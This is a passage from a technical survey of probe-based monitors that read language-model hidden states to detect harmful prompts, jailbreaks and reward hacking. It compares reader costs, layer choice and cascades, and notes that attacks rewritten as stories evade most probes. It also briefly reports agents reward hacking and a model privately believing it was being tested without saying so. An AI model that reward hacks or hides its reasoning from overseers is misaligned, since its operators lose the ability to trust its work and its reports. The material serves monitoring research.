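The separation is clear for toxicity. Removing about 190 probe-only features cut the score by 60% without changing any next token, while removing about 350 output-only features changed every token but barely affected the score. The separation is less clear for truthfulness, where probe-only features account for less than a third of the score and affect a quarter of the tokens. Most of the truthfulness score depends on features that the output also needs. In Llama-3.2-1B, the toxicity result held up, but the truthfulness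 probe was barely better than chance, and removing its 11 features had no effect.

Part of this separation follows from how the groups were chosen, since output-only features are defined as those that matter little for the probe. The test also measures effects on only the next token, so it could miss a representation of toxicity that doesn't change that token but influences whether the model objects two sentences later.

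The features are more informative about where toxicity comes from. Two features in the first layer provide most of the signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence and the other to swear words and slurs, and the probe's score shifts by more than 17 points when either is active. Yet accuracy rises most steeply at the belief layer for toxicity, layer 22 of 26, some twenty layers after these features.

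Palit and colleagues chose pairs of toxic sentences and their polite versions so that the probe could not rely on topical keywords. But the pairs hold only the topic constant, so the probe could still rely on the rude words that distinguish the two versions. From about layer 10 on, the graphs of neighbouring layers shared roughly 90% of their features in the examples shown, which is also consistent with later layers mostly carrying the signal forward.

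Palit and colleagues also found that the shape of these graphs predicts which layers have accurate probes, with a rank correlation of 0.91 in Gemma. Layers with accurate probes tend to have a few dominant features. In Llama, the relationship within each concept was much weaker and may be zero. The method cannot find features that the transcoder misses, and because it holds attention fixed, it cannot explain why attention moved content from one token rather than another.

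### Which of a probe's features change the answer

Tiwari and colleagues looked inside a single probe direction. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct true and false statements and told it to answer incorrectly. At layer 20, the direction separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a hidden state as a sum of features with activations fᵢ and fixed directions dᵢ, so that

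w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Ranking features by the size of w·dᵢ can help find those behind the probe, but it can give a high rank to a feature that contributes almost nothing because fᵢ is almost always zero. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also used training to select a small set of features that reproduces the probe's score, taking their activations into account.

Removing the 16 best-aligned features flipped the model's answer between "True" and "False" in 6.1% of cases. Removing the 16 features from the activation-aware selection flipped it in 17.6%, and removing 16 random features flipped it in 0.8%. Only three features were in both the best-aligned and activation-aware sets. In a separate comparison, removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the 16 activation-aware features, out of the autoencoder's 16,384, account for almost the whole effect.

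The flips did not make the model more honest. In a related test with features that both the probe and the model's output were sensitive to, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

The probe is nearly perfect, but removing the corresponding direction leaves 82% of the answers unchanged. The model may use other directions for those answers, or later layers may restore what was removed. The study mainly covers a single layer of one model, so the percentages may not hold for other layers or models. The formula still explains why a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to what the model uses.

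### Formed here, readable here, used by the model

These experiments separate three claims that are easy to confuse when accuracy rises. A concept is formed at a layer and position if the network computes it there. It is readable there if a specified reader can predict it from the hidden state. The model uses it there if changing it changes what the model does. In network A, the label is formed at the word and readable at both tokens. Whether anything uses it depends on what follows layer 2.

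How much a model uses a concept can also change while a probe's ability to read it stays the same. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how sensitive the next-token loss is to changes along a probe's directions, compared with changes along the directions of a probe for random labels. During the training of two Pythia models, this sensitivity rose and then fell for several concepts whose probe performance had levelled off at a high value.

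For a monitor to work, the concept must be readable by a method the monitor can run, on the inputs it will receive. A monitor at the full stop works equally well in networks A and B, and a toxicity monitor works just as well even though the features it reads don't change the next token. Where the concept was formed matters indirectly. If the signal is only alarming wording, a text classifier could find it too, and an attacker could avoid it by rephrasing. If attention moved the concept from another token, the monitor could perhaps read it at that token in an earlier layer.

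Whether the model uses the concept matters to an operator who wants to change the model's behaviour by editing hidden states, or to predict that behaviour from the probe's score. The truth probe identified true statements almost perfectly while the model, as instructed, gave wrong answers to 60% of them. The probe would have worked well as a monitor for false statements in the prompt, but its score alone would not have shown that the model was answering falsely.

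## What monitors can read at different costs

An operator can use readers ranging from a weighted sum to a second language model, which needs up to two million times as much arithmetic as the weighted sum. A more flexible reader has at least as much V-information available, but after training it may not perform better on the prompts it receives in deployment.

### The cost of a weighted sum

On hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token and, counting the bias, 4,096 additions. In a model with 8 billion parameters, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The ratio is

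(2 × 8,000,000,000) / (2 × 4,096) ≈ 2,000,000

so the probe adds about 0.00005% to the model's arithmetic. This leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which make the model more expensive still on long prompts. The same counting gives rough costs for other readers, if the model has 32 layers:

| Reader | Operations per token | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
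| MLP with two layers of 100 units and ten attention heads | 840,000 | 0.005% |
| Polynomial of degree 5 | 2.1 million | 0.013% |
| One extra transformer layer | 500 million | 3% |
| Separate model, a quarter of the size | 4 billion | 25% |
| Separate model, same size | 16 billion | 100% |

The first four reuse the model's hidden states, while a separate model starts again from the text.

### Combining the entries of one vector

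An MLP probe with one hidden layer has a trained matrix A and a list of output weights a:

s = a·relu(A h) + b

Unlike a linear probe, a nonlinear probe can compute an XOR, so it could read whether a negated sentence is true at a layer that still represents "the city and country match" and "there is a 'not'" as separate facts.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use products of entries instead. Their classifier averages a prompt's hidden states into one vector z and computes

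s = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

with k from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Squaring the weighted sum u·z produces every product of two entries. With a free weight for each product, the pairs alone would need 4,096², or 16.8 million, weights, and the five-way products about 10¹⁸.

Oldfield and colleagues first train b and w as an ordinary linear probe. They then freeze these and train the squared terms, then the cubes, and so on, so the monitor can stop after any power. It stops as soon as the probability is close enough to 0 or 1, and computes the higher terms only for unclear prompts. With suitable thresholds, this often did about as well as the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more compute than the linear probe.

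They trained on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to mislead safety systems. The validation prompts are a random fifth of the training prompts. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags.

| Model | Linear, validation | Linear, test | MLP, test | Polynomial, validation | Polynomial, test |
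|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 98.34 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.77 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 97.62 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 98.13 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 97.18 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe scored between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher than the linear probe on test prompts. Both probes scored between 9 and 13 points lower on test prompts than on validation prompts. On Qwen3, the polynomial probe's lead was 1.85 points on validation prompts and almost zero on test prompts, so nearly all of its advantage was specific to the training collection. The gains were larger for some kinds of harm, up to 10% in accuracy on certain models.

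### Choosing among tokens

A probe that averages over all tokens will hardly notice a short attack in a long prompt. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. With yⱼ for the output of a small MLP at token j, one attention head computes

s = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

where q and v are trained vectors, and the probe adds up the results of several heads. The monitor can keep both sums as running totals, so it doesn't have to go back over earlier tokens when a new one arrives.

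Attention helps only up to a certain prompt length. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens and the probe gives each of them 400 times the weight of an ordinary token. The attack then gets 98% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 4% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained probes on one layer, halfway through the model, using 3,175 short examples, 1,969 of them attacks. Their tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens, which combined a request with code from several software projects. The table shows how often some of their monitors missed attacks and how often they flagged harmless long prompts.

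| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
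| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The moving average comes from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study by Anthropic. It costs little more than the mean. A linear probe gives each token a score sₜ, the monitor computes

mₜ = ½sₜ + ½mₜ₋₁

and the highest mₜ is the prompt's score. Only the last few tokens count for much in each mₜ, so the length of the prompt cannot dilute an attack.

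A maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer prompt gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, the monitor would flag 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens but 59% of those with 900,000. Averaging within short windows before taking the maximum reduces this risk, because several neighbouring tokens then have to score high together. Kramár and colleagues use windows of ten tokens and average within each using attention weights.

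Kramár and colleagues took the window idea from McKenzie and colleagues' *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations. Kramár and colleagues cite it as evidence that probes do this reliably.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times as much compute. An automated search with AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best, reached a solution similar to the hand-made one. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs, and both designs the researchers picked out used something like a maximum over tokens.

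Kramár and colleagues compare monitors by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The windowed probe had an error of 2.64% and the mean linear probe 6.18%. A variant of the windowed probe had an error of 2.50%, which is higher than those of Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) but lower than that of the smaller Flash Lite (3.71%). The paper nonetheless says that this variant outperforms all the language models. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

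The linear probes in this comparison may also be weaker than they need to be. On public datasets with Gemma-2 9B, the same training code produced linear probes with a median AUC of 0.814. Logistic regression probes from earlier work, which are also linear, reached 0.944, and the best designs reached 0.975. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings chosen for much larger probes. So on short prompts, some of the apparent benefit of a stronger reader may come from better training. Better training would not fix the failure on long prompts, because averaging dilutes the attack whatever the probe's weights are.

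### Reusing the model's last layers

Cunningham and colleagues trained a second copy of the model's last layer as the monitor, instead of a small probe. The monitored model runs as usual up to that layer. The copy then processes the resulting activations, along with a question added to the end of the prompt, and predicts "harmful" or "not". It has its own attention and a large MLP, and it starts from trained weights, so it can combine evidence from many tokens in ways that a small probe would have to learn from scratch.

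They trained their monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. They tested the monitors on about 6,500 harmful prompts, including some disguised in ways that had not appeared in training. The monitored models came from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, and the comparison was with separate classifiers based on smaller models. They scored each monitor by the area under its ROC curve, counting only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, because a monitor with more false alarms than that is of little use.

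The compute figures below are shares of the monitored model's computation. All except the 3% are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the models' exact design secret.

| Reader | Approximate cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 0.1% | Below a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear, at the end of an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
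| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate model costing 25% |

Changing how the linear probe combines its token scores made more difference than replacing the 0.6% model with one that uses more than three times as much compute. The added question takes more compute because the full model has to process it, and it slightly delays the answer. Reading the prompt with either of the probes that use less compute causes no delay.

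The moving average looks better here than it did on Gemini, where it flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose its threshold on much shorter prompts, and a maximum is sensitive to prompt length.

### Having the model assess its own conversation

A monitoring system can also use the whole model to read a conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused.

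This takes little extra computation because the model has already stored the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. It only has to process the new tokens, which can attend to every earlier position at every layer. If the instruction and the assessment take 70 tokens and the conversation has 5,000, the extra computation is roughly 1.4%. On real traffic it is less than 2%, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method.

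On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't capture mistakes that both make.

A false-positive rate of 1% is also high when harmful conversations are rare. If one in 1,000 were harmful, 100,000 conversations would produce 78 correct flags and 999 false ones. Anthropic does not use the flags to block answers. 凤凰网 reports that the system groups them by organisation every night and passes accounts with repeated high-priority flags to the safety team. Grouping helps because false flags should be spread across many accounts, while persistent misuse is concentrated in a few. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

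The reader also becomes more accurate as the model gets larger. In a test of four model sizes, 凤凰网 reports, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. When the training data left out cyberattacks or fraud, the model still caught nearly as many of those cases. A probe trained for a single kind of harm has no comparable general knowledge. But the same weights produce the answer and the assessment, so a prompt that misleads the model in its answer may also mislead it in its assessment.

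### Reading the text with a separate model

A separate model used as a monitor needs no access to hidden states, and an operator can change its task by rewriting its instructions. Its cost depends on its size. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

A separate model can miss things that a probe finds with less computation. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, examined reward hacking in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking is when an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the task, for example by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire computed a direction from the difference between mean hidden states on simple synthetic code examples. This direction also responded to ordinary web text about cheating and gaming a metric. Probes for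 this signal caught cases of reward hacking that language models missed when they read the agents' written reasoning.

An agent's hidden states are a function of the text it has processed, so a monitor without limits could work from that text alone. But a separate model doesn't repeat the agent's computation, and the agent's written reasoning is only part of the text it processed.

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. A monitor that flagged every run would be right at least half the time, so on these benchmarks the false-positive rate is much more informative than the share of flags that are correct. Goodfire proposes pausing runs when the probe fires, or using the probe to find faulty tasks that reward cheating. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) also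 uses hidden states to look for reward hacking while a model is still writing, whereas text monitors often judge a finished response.

Some methods for reading hidden states take more computation than running the monitored model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. Writing a 100-token description takes about 100 times as much computation as the model uses for one token, which is too much for reading every token in ordinary traffic. But the method needs no labels, so it suits an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it turned up cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but had not written this in its output.

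### Combining cheap and expensive readers

In a cascade, a cheap reader handles the clear cases and passes the rest to an expensive one. If the first costs c₁ per prompt, the second costs c₂, and a fraction f of prompts goes on to the second, the average cost is

c₁ + f·c₂

If a probe uses 0.1% of the monitored model's compute and passes 5% of inputs to a second stage as large as that model, the two stages together use 5.1% of the model's compute. Cunningham and colleagues used this design to cut the monitor's compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance. A retrained layer was generally the best first stage, but when total compute was below 5% of the monitored model's, the moving-average probe did better because it uses so little.

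Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The monitor treats prompts that score below the lower one as harmless and prompts that score above the upper one as harmful, and Gemini judges those in between. Because the two thresholds settle prompts at opposite ends of the probe's ranking, their effects on the total error add up. One can therefore calculate separately for each end how much error each skipped call to Gemini would add, and start by skipping the calls that add the least.

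A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost also did better than Flash. The error bars are wide, so the exact order is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues, who saw the same effect, explain that a weak first stage can improve on a strong second stage because the two make different mistakes, so the first removes many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged.

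### When the choice of layer matters less

A monitor gains nothing from reading a later layer if it can do the computation in between itself. For example, the polynomial classifier can read the label at every layer of the XOR network. A monitor that reads all tokens can also read a label before the network copies it to another token. Network A computed the label at the word and copied it to the full stop one layer later, so an attention probe could read the label one layer earlier than a probe at the full stop.

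Cunningham and colleagues came close to testing this on a real model. Besides the single layer, they retrained the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, so each reader started from hidden states at a different depth. Performance showed no clear trend with depth, and any differences were within the variation between training runs. These readers began with the model's own weights for the layers they replaced, so they could already do most of the computation that makes a later layer easier to read. A small MLP with random initial weights starts without that computation, so the layer it reads should still matter.

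Self-assessment doesn't require choosing a layer, since the new tokens pass through every layer. Most operators would run small probes on all traffic, and Oldfield and colleagues note that these still require a search for a suitable layer.

### Few examples and unfamiliar prompts

A flexible reader trained on few examples can fit the labels in many ways that fail on new prompts. The number of weights is only a rough guide to this risk. The small MLP in the Gemini probes would have about 420,000 weights if it read hidden states of 4,096 numbers. That is over a hundred weights for each training example, yet Kramár and colleagues saw little or no overfitting on their validation prompts. Oldfield and colleagues had tens of thousands of examples and expect their polynomials to need stronger penalties with fewer examples.

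Chance also has a larger effect on flexible readers. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation prompts. Choosing the starting point this way lowered the weighted error by 0.8 points on average, while replacing the mean linear probe with the best design lowered it by 3.9 points. Another starting point would often have done much better on the test prompts, but the researchers could not identify it using the validation prompts.

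The ranking of readers on unfamiliar prompts depends on how those prompts differ from familiar ones. For known templates that disguise a harmful request, the windowed probe missed 2.4% of attacks, compared with 8.7% for Flash and 70% for the mean linear probe. When another model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the windowed probe missed 42%, not much better than the mean linear probe at 48%, while Flash missed 21%. The moving-average probe missed 14% of these, but it flagged 75% of harmless longer conversations about security. Attackers who keep adjusting their prompts to a particular monitor will probably get past any of these readers more often than such fixed tests suggest.

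Comparing monitors on held-out prompts from the training collection can lead an operator to choose the wrong one. In Cunningham and colleagues' experiments, retrained layers of a larger model had a much higher loss on these validation prompts than fully trained smaller models that did equally well on the test prompts. The researchers think the larger model generalises better to unfamiliar disguises. An operator who compared the monitors only by validation loss would have chosen a small separate model, which needs several times as much compute to detect attacks equally well.

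## Choosing which layers to monitor

An operator who compares layers on held-out prompts from the training collection can choose the wrong layer, just as they can choose the wrong reader. A better rule is to first fix a reader that the operator has the resources to run and the share of harmless requests that the monitor may flag. The operator then chooses the layer, or set of layers, that catches the most harmful prompts in collections unlike the training data.

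### The selection rule

Let α be the allowed false-alarm rate and S a set of layers, possibly just one. For each candidate S, the operator trains the reader and then scores a separate sample of harmless requests from ordinary traffic. The threshold T is the lowest score that at most a share α of these requests reach. The candidates then compete on

D(S) = share of harmful prompts in an unfamiliar collection that score T or higher

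An operator with several labelled collections can leave out each one in turn, train on the rest, and average D(S) over the collections left out. The chosen layers still need a final test on a collection that wasn't used to choose them.

Setting the threshold precisely requires many harmless prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, note that with 1,000 harmless prompts, a threshold set to flag 1% of them sits near the tenth-highest score. A count of ten varies by about √10 from sample to sample, so the true rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. With 5,000 prompts, the threshold sits near the fiftieth-highest score, and the error falls from about a third of the rate to a seventh. An allowed rate of 0.1% would need ten times as many prompts for the same relative precision.

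### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. The monitor is allowed to flag 1% of the other 999,000, which makes 9,990 false alarms a day whichever layer it reads. The operator has trained linear probes on three layers, and the day's harmful requests resemble the unfamiliar collection more than the training data.

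| Layer | Caught, familiar prompts | Caught, unfamiliar prompts | Catches per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 90% | 55% | 550 | 9,990 | 5.2% |
| 18 | 92% | 70% | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |
| 30 | 95% | 45% | 450 | 9,990 | 4.3% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which at layer 18 is 700 / (700 + 9,990). An operator who looked only at familiar prompts would choose layer 30 and expect 950 catches a day. The actual number would be 450, which is 250 fewer than at layer 18.

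Even at layer 18, more than nine flags in ten are wrong. That may be acceptable if a flag only sends the request to a second check, but not if it blocks the answer. Suppose the operator does want to block, and lowers the allowed rate to 0.1%, or 999 false alarms a day. Layer 12 might now catch 42% of unfamiliar attacks and layer 18 only 35%:

Layer 12: 420 / (420 + 999) = 30% precision

Layer 18: 350 / (350 + 999) = 26% precision

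The ranking of layers can change like this if a few harmless prompts score very high at layer 18. They hardly affect the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, but they greatly raise the threshold for a 0.1% rate. The operator therefore has to choose the false-alarm rate before comparing layers.

### What familiar data hide

Probes often score about the same at most layers when the test prompts resemble the training prompts, so a half-point difference between two layers is weak evidence that one is better. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that larger differences can appear when the test data differ from the training data. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's own answer was reliable. A probe scores 1 for ranking the answers perfectly and 0 for ranking them no better than chance. The table gives average scores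 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Training data | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| A mix of other datasets | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Datasets for a different task | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The gap grows from 0.06 to 0.30. In Llama, early layers also did much worse than middle ones on unfamiliar data. The choice of token position also mattered mainly on unfamiliar data. Reading the last token of the answer was almost as good as averaging over the answer on familiar data (0.57 against 0.58), but much worse after training on a different task (0.09 against 0.25).

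Linear probes still worked when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset, so the hidden states still contained the information. But the relation between the hidden states and the label changed from one dataset to another. A good layer to monitor is therefore one where the same direction works for many kinds of prompt, and finding it requires testing on more than one kind.

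These probes predict errors rather than harm, so the advantage of middle layers may not apply to every monitor. The probes were also unreliable even at a good layer. On short answers from unfamiliar datasets, the middle-layer probe did worse than an untrained method that uses the probability the model gave its own answer.

Image models show a related pattern. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) conclude that deeper layers of vision transformers become worse for probing mainly because the new images differ from those used to train the network. Within a layer, the best place to read was inside the feedforward part (equivalent to the MLP) when this difference was large, and the rescaled output of the attention part when it was small.

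Other choices can matter more than the layer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Layer choice, training data and the method of combining tokens each mattered much less. Picking the best probe for each type of deception after the fact raised the AUC by 0.108, while the best single probe raised it by 0.032. An operator with a specific threat in mind should therefore choose the layer using examples of that threat.

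### Why information and entropy are the wrong criteria

Mutual information cannot identify a useful layer to monitor, because the first layer always has the highest value or ties for it, and no set of layers has a higher value than its earliest layer alone.

The entropy of the hidden states does differ between layers, but it would rank them in the same order for toxicity, deception and the language of the prompt. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, use it for a purpose where this is less of a problem. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them. The small model reads hidden states from a few layers of the large one, and Goel and colleagues choose these layers by matrix entropy:

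entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ²

The σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of hidden states, so pᵢ is the share of the states' total squared length that lies along direction i. The entropy is high when the states spread evenly over many directions. For a Qwen model with 36 layers, this method gave layers 5, 23 and 35 instead of the usual 2, 18 and 33, and the large model accepted 1.6% to 2.2% more drafted tokens. A drafting model has to predict every kind of token, so varied input plausibly helps it. But entropy was also high at the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so Goel and colleagues added the condition that a single chosen layer must lie in the second half of the network.

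The layer with the highest entropy can be the worst one to monitor. Suppose one layer has a single active entry, which is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Its states all lie along one direction, so the entropy is zero, and a linear probe reads the label perfectly. Another layer has ten independent entries, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a prompt is harmful if the first two differ. The entropy is log 10, the highest possible with ten entries, but the label is the XOR of two entries, so a linear probe obtains no information about it.

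### One layer, all layers or the path between them

An operator who cannot tell which layer is best can read several. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared the options for detecting harmful prompts on nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, using seven collections of prompts. All the readers in the table use the last token of the prompt.

The single-layer reader is a linear probe on the layer that did best in validation. Two other readers compute one score per layer, one using linear probes and the other using differences of means, and each combines its scores with a second linear classifier. A fourth reader takes only the changes in the hidden state from each layer to the next as input, and processes them in order with an LSTM, a small recurrent network. The fifth, Geometry-Lite, measures in three ways how close the state at each layer is to harmful and harmless examples,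 then summarises the results in 39 numbers.

| Reader | AUC, familiar | Caught at 1% false alarms, familiar | Caught at 5% false alarms, familiar | AUC, collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 34.1% | 68.6% | 0.842 |
| All layers, differences of means | 0.911 | 28.0% | 57.4% | 0.889 |
| All layers, linear probes | 0.954 | 38.5% | 74.7% | 0.889 |
| Changes between layers, LSTM | 0.945 | 35.8% | 69.4% | 0.897 |
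| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 40.9% | 75.0% | 0.898 |

Combining linear probes from all layers raised the AUC by 0.047 on unfamiliar data but by only 0.013 on familiar data, which is the usual test. Differences of means did worst on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data they beat the best single layer in 46 of 63 combinations of model and collection.

Sim and Park explain this by measuring the distance between harmful and harmless prompts relative to the variation within each group. In the later layers, the linear probes' scores separated the two groups of training prompts by 2.7, while the scores from differences of means separated them by only 1.0. On the three hardest collections, when they were left out of training, the probes' separation fell to 0.85, while the separation from differences of means stayed at 0.95. Training a probe increases the separation, but part of that increase is specific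 to the training prompts.

Monitoring more layers did not always help. On familiar prompts from the same three hard collections, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best single layer caught 20.0% of harmful prompts, the combined linear probes 18.7% and Geometry-Lite 20.6%. These differences are too small to rank the methods, because results varied by about eight percentage points between models and training runs. An operator who needs a low false-alarm rate on difficult prompts therefore cannot assume that more layers will help.

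Tracking how a prompt's internal state moves between layers seems to add little to knowing where it lies at each layer. Geometry-Lite describes each prompt with 39 numbers. Those that measure how far the prompt lies on the harmful side, and at how many layers, reached an AUC of 0.954 on familiar data by themselves. Those that measure movement towards the harmful side reached 0.900, and all 39 together reached 0.955.

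In theory, a linear reader with free weights obtains exactly the same V-information from the list of states as from the first state and the list of changes, because an affine map converts each version into the other. A reader of the path can do better only if it applies nonlinear functions, as the LSTM does, or if the changes make training easier.

### Why joined layers help a limited reader

The earliest layer in a set determines the later ones, but a linear reader can't compute them from it. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be fair coin flips, let n be a random whole number from 0 to 9, and let the label be y = x₁ XOR x₂.

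Layer A: (x₁, x₂, n)

Layer B: y + n

Layer A contains one bit about the label, but a linear probe there gets at most 75% right, as in the earlier XOR example. At layer B, the sum reveals the label only when it is 0 or 10, so no reader can get more than 55% right. A linear probe on both layers can subtract n from y + n, so it is always right. Joining the layers adds no information about the label beyond the one bit in layer A, but it raises the linear V-information from zero to one bit.

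A similar subtraction is possible in real transformers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the state after layer 20 minus the state after layer 10 is exactly what layers 11 to 20 added. A probe that reads both states can use this difference to exclude earlier content that would otherwise obscure what those layers added.

Averaging out errors is another advantage. Suppose k layers give scores with the same separation and the same amount of noise, and the noise in any two has correlation ρ. The variance of the noise in their average is the variance at one layer times

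(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so ρ should be high. With 30 layers and ρ = 0.8, the factor is 0.81, and the separation measured in standard deviations grows by 11%. If the separation starts at 2 and the scores are normally distributed, the AUC rises only from 0.92 to 0.94, but the share of positive cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate rises from 37% to 46%. A small gain in AUC can therefore matter a lot for a monitor with a strict threshold.

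A probe that reads all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B at once has 131,072 weights, too many to determine well from a few hundred labelled prompts. Training one probe per layer and combining only their scores is safer because the combining step has just 32 weights, but this method cannot subtract an individual entry in one layer from an entry in another. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses this approach for sabotage and deception, with separate probes at six fixed depths from 30% to 90% of the way through the network. It also divides each layer's states by their typical length to offset their growth with depth.

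In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) use training to set how much each layer counts. Their reader summarises the tokens within each layer and then combines the layers' summaries, during the same pass that generates the answer. Versions of the reader range from simple pooling to a network with 35 million weights. They report results competitive with those of much larger separate classifiers, at nearly the speed of the model alone.

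### Reading every layer in Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a study by Anthropic, tests joined layers in the setting closest to real use. The monitor is meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token, a single linear probe reads the hidden states of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one vector.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score while the model is still writing. The researchers first average its raw score over the last 16 tokens, which gives z̄ₜ at token t, and then minimise

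loss = Σ wₜ · (cross-entropy at token t), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so training doesn't push the score up during the harmless opening of an exchange that turns harmful later. In a harmless exchange, a token with a high score gets most of the weight, so training penalizes a confident false alarm heavily. In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it needs only one stored number.

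The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get past the safeguards. None of these people's attempts appeared in the training data. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that used all layers, and more succeeded against every probe that used fewer. The full probe performed nearly as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

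This procedure follows most of the selection rule because it fixes the reader and the false-alarm rate, then counts the attacks from new attackers that the reader misses. The result is limited to one family of harms and a large training set. An operator with a few hundred examples might find that fewer layers work better.

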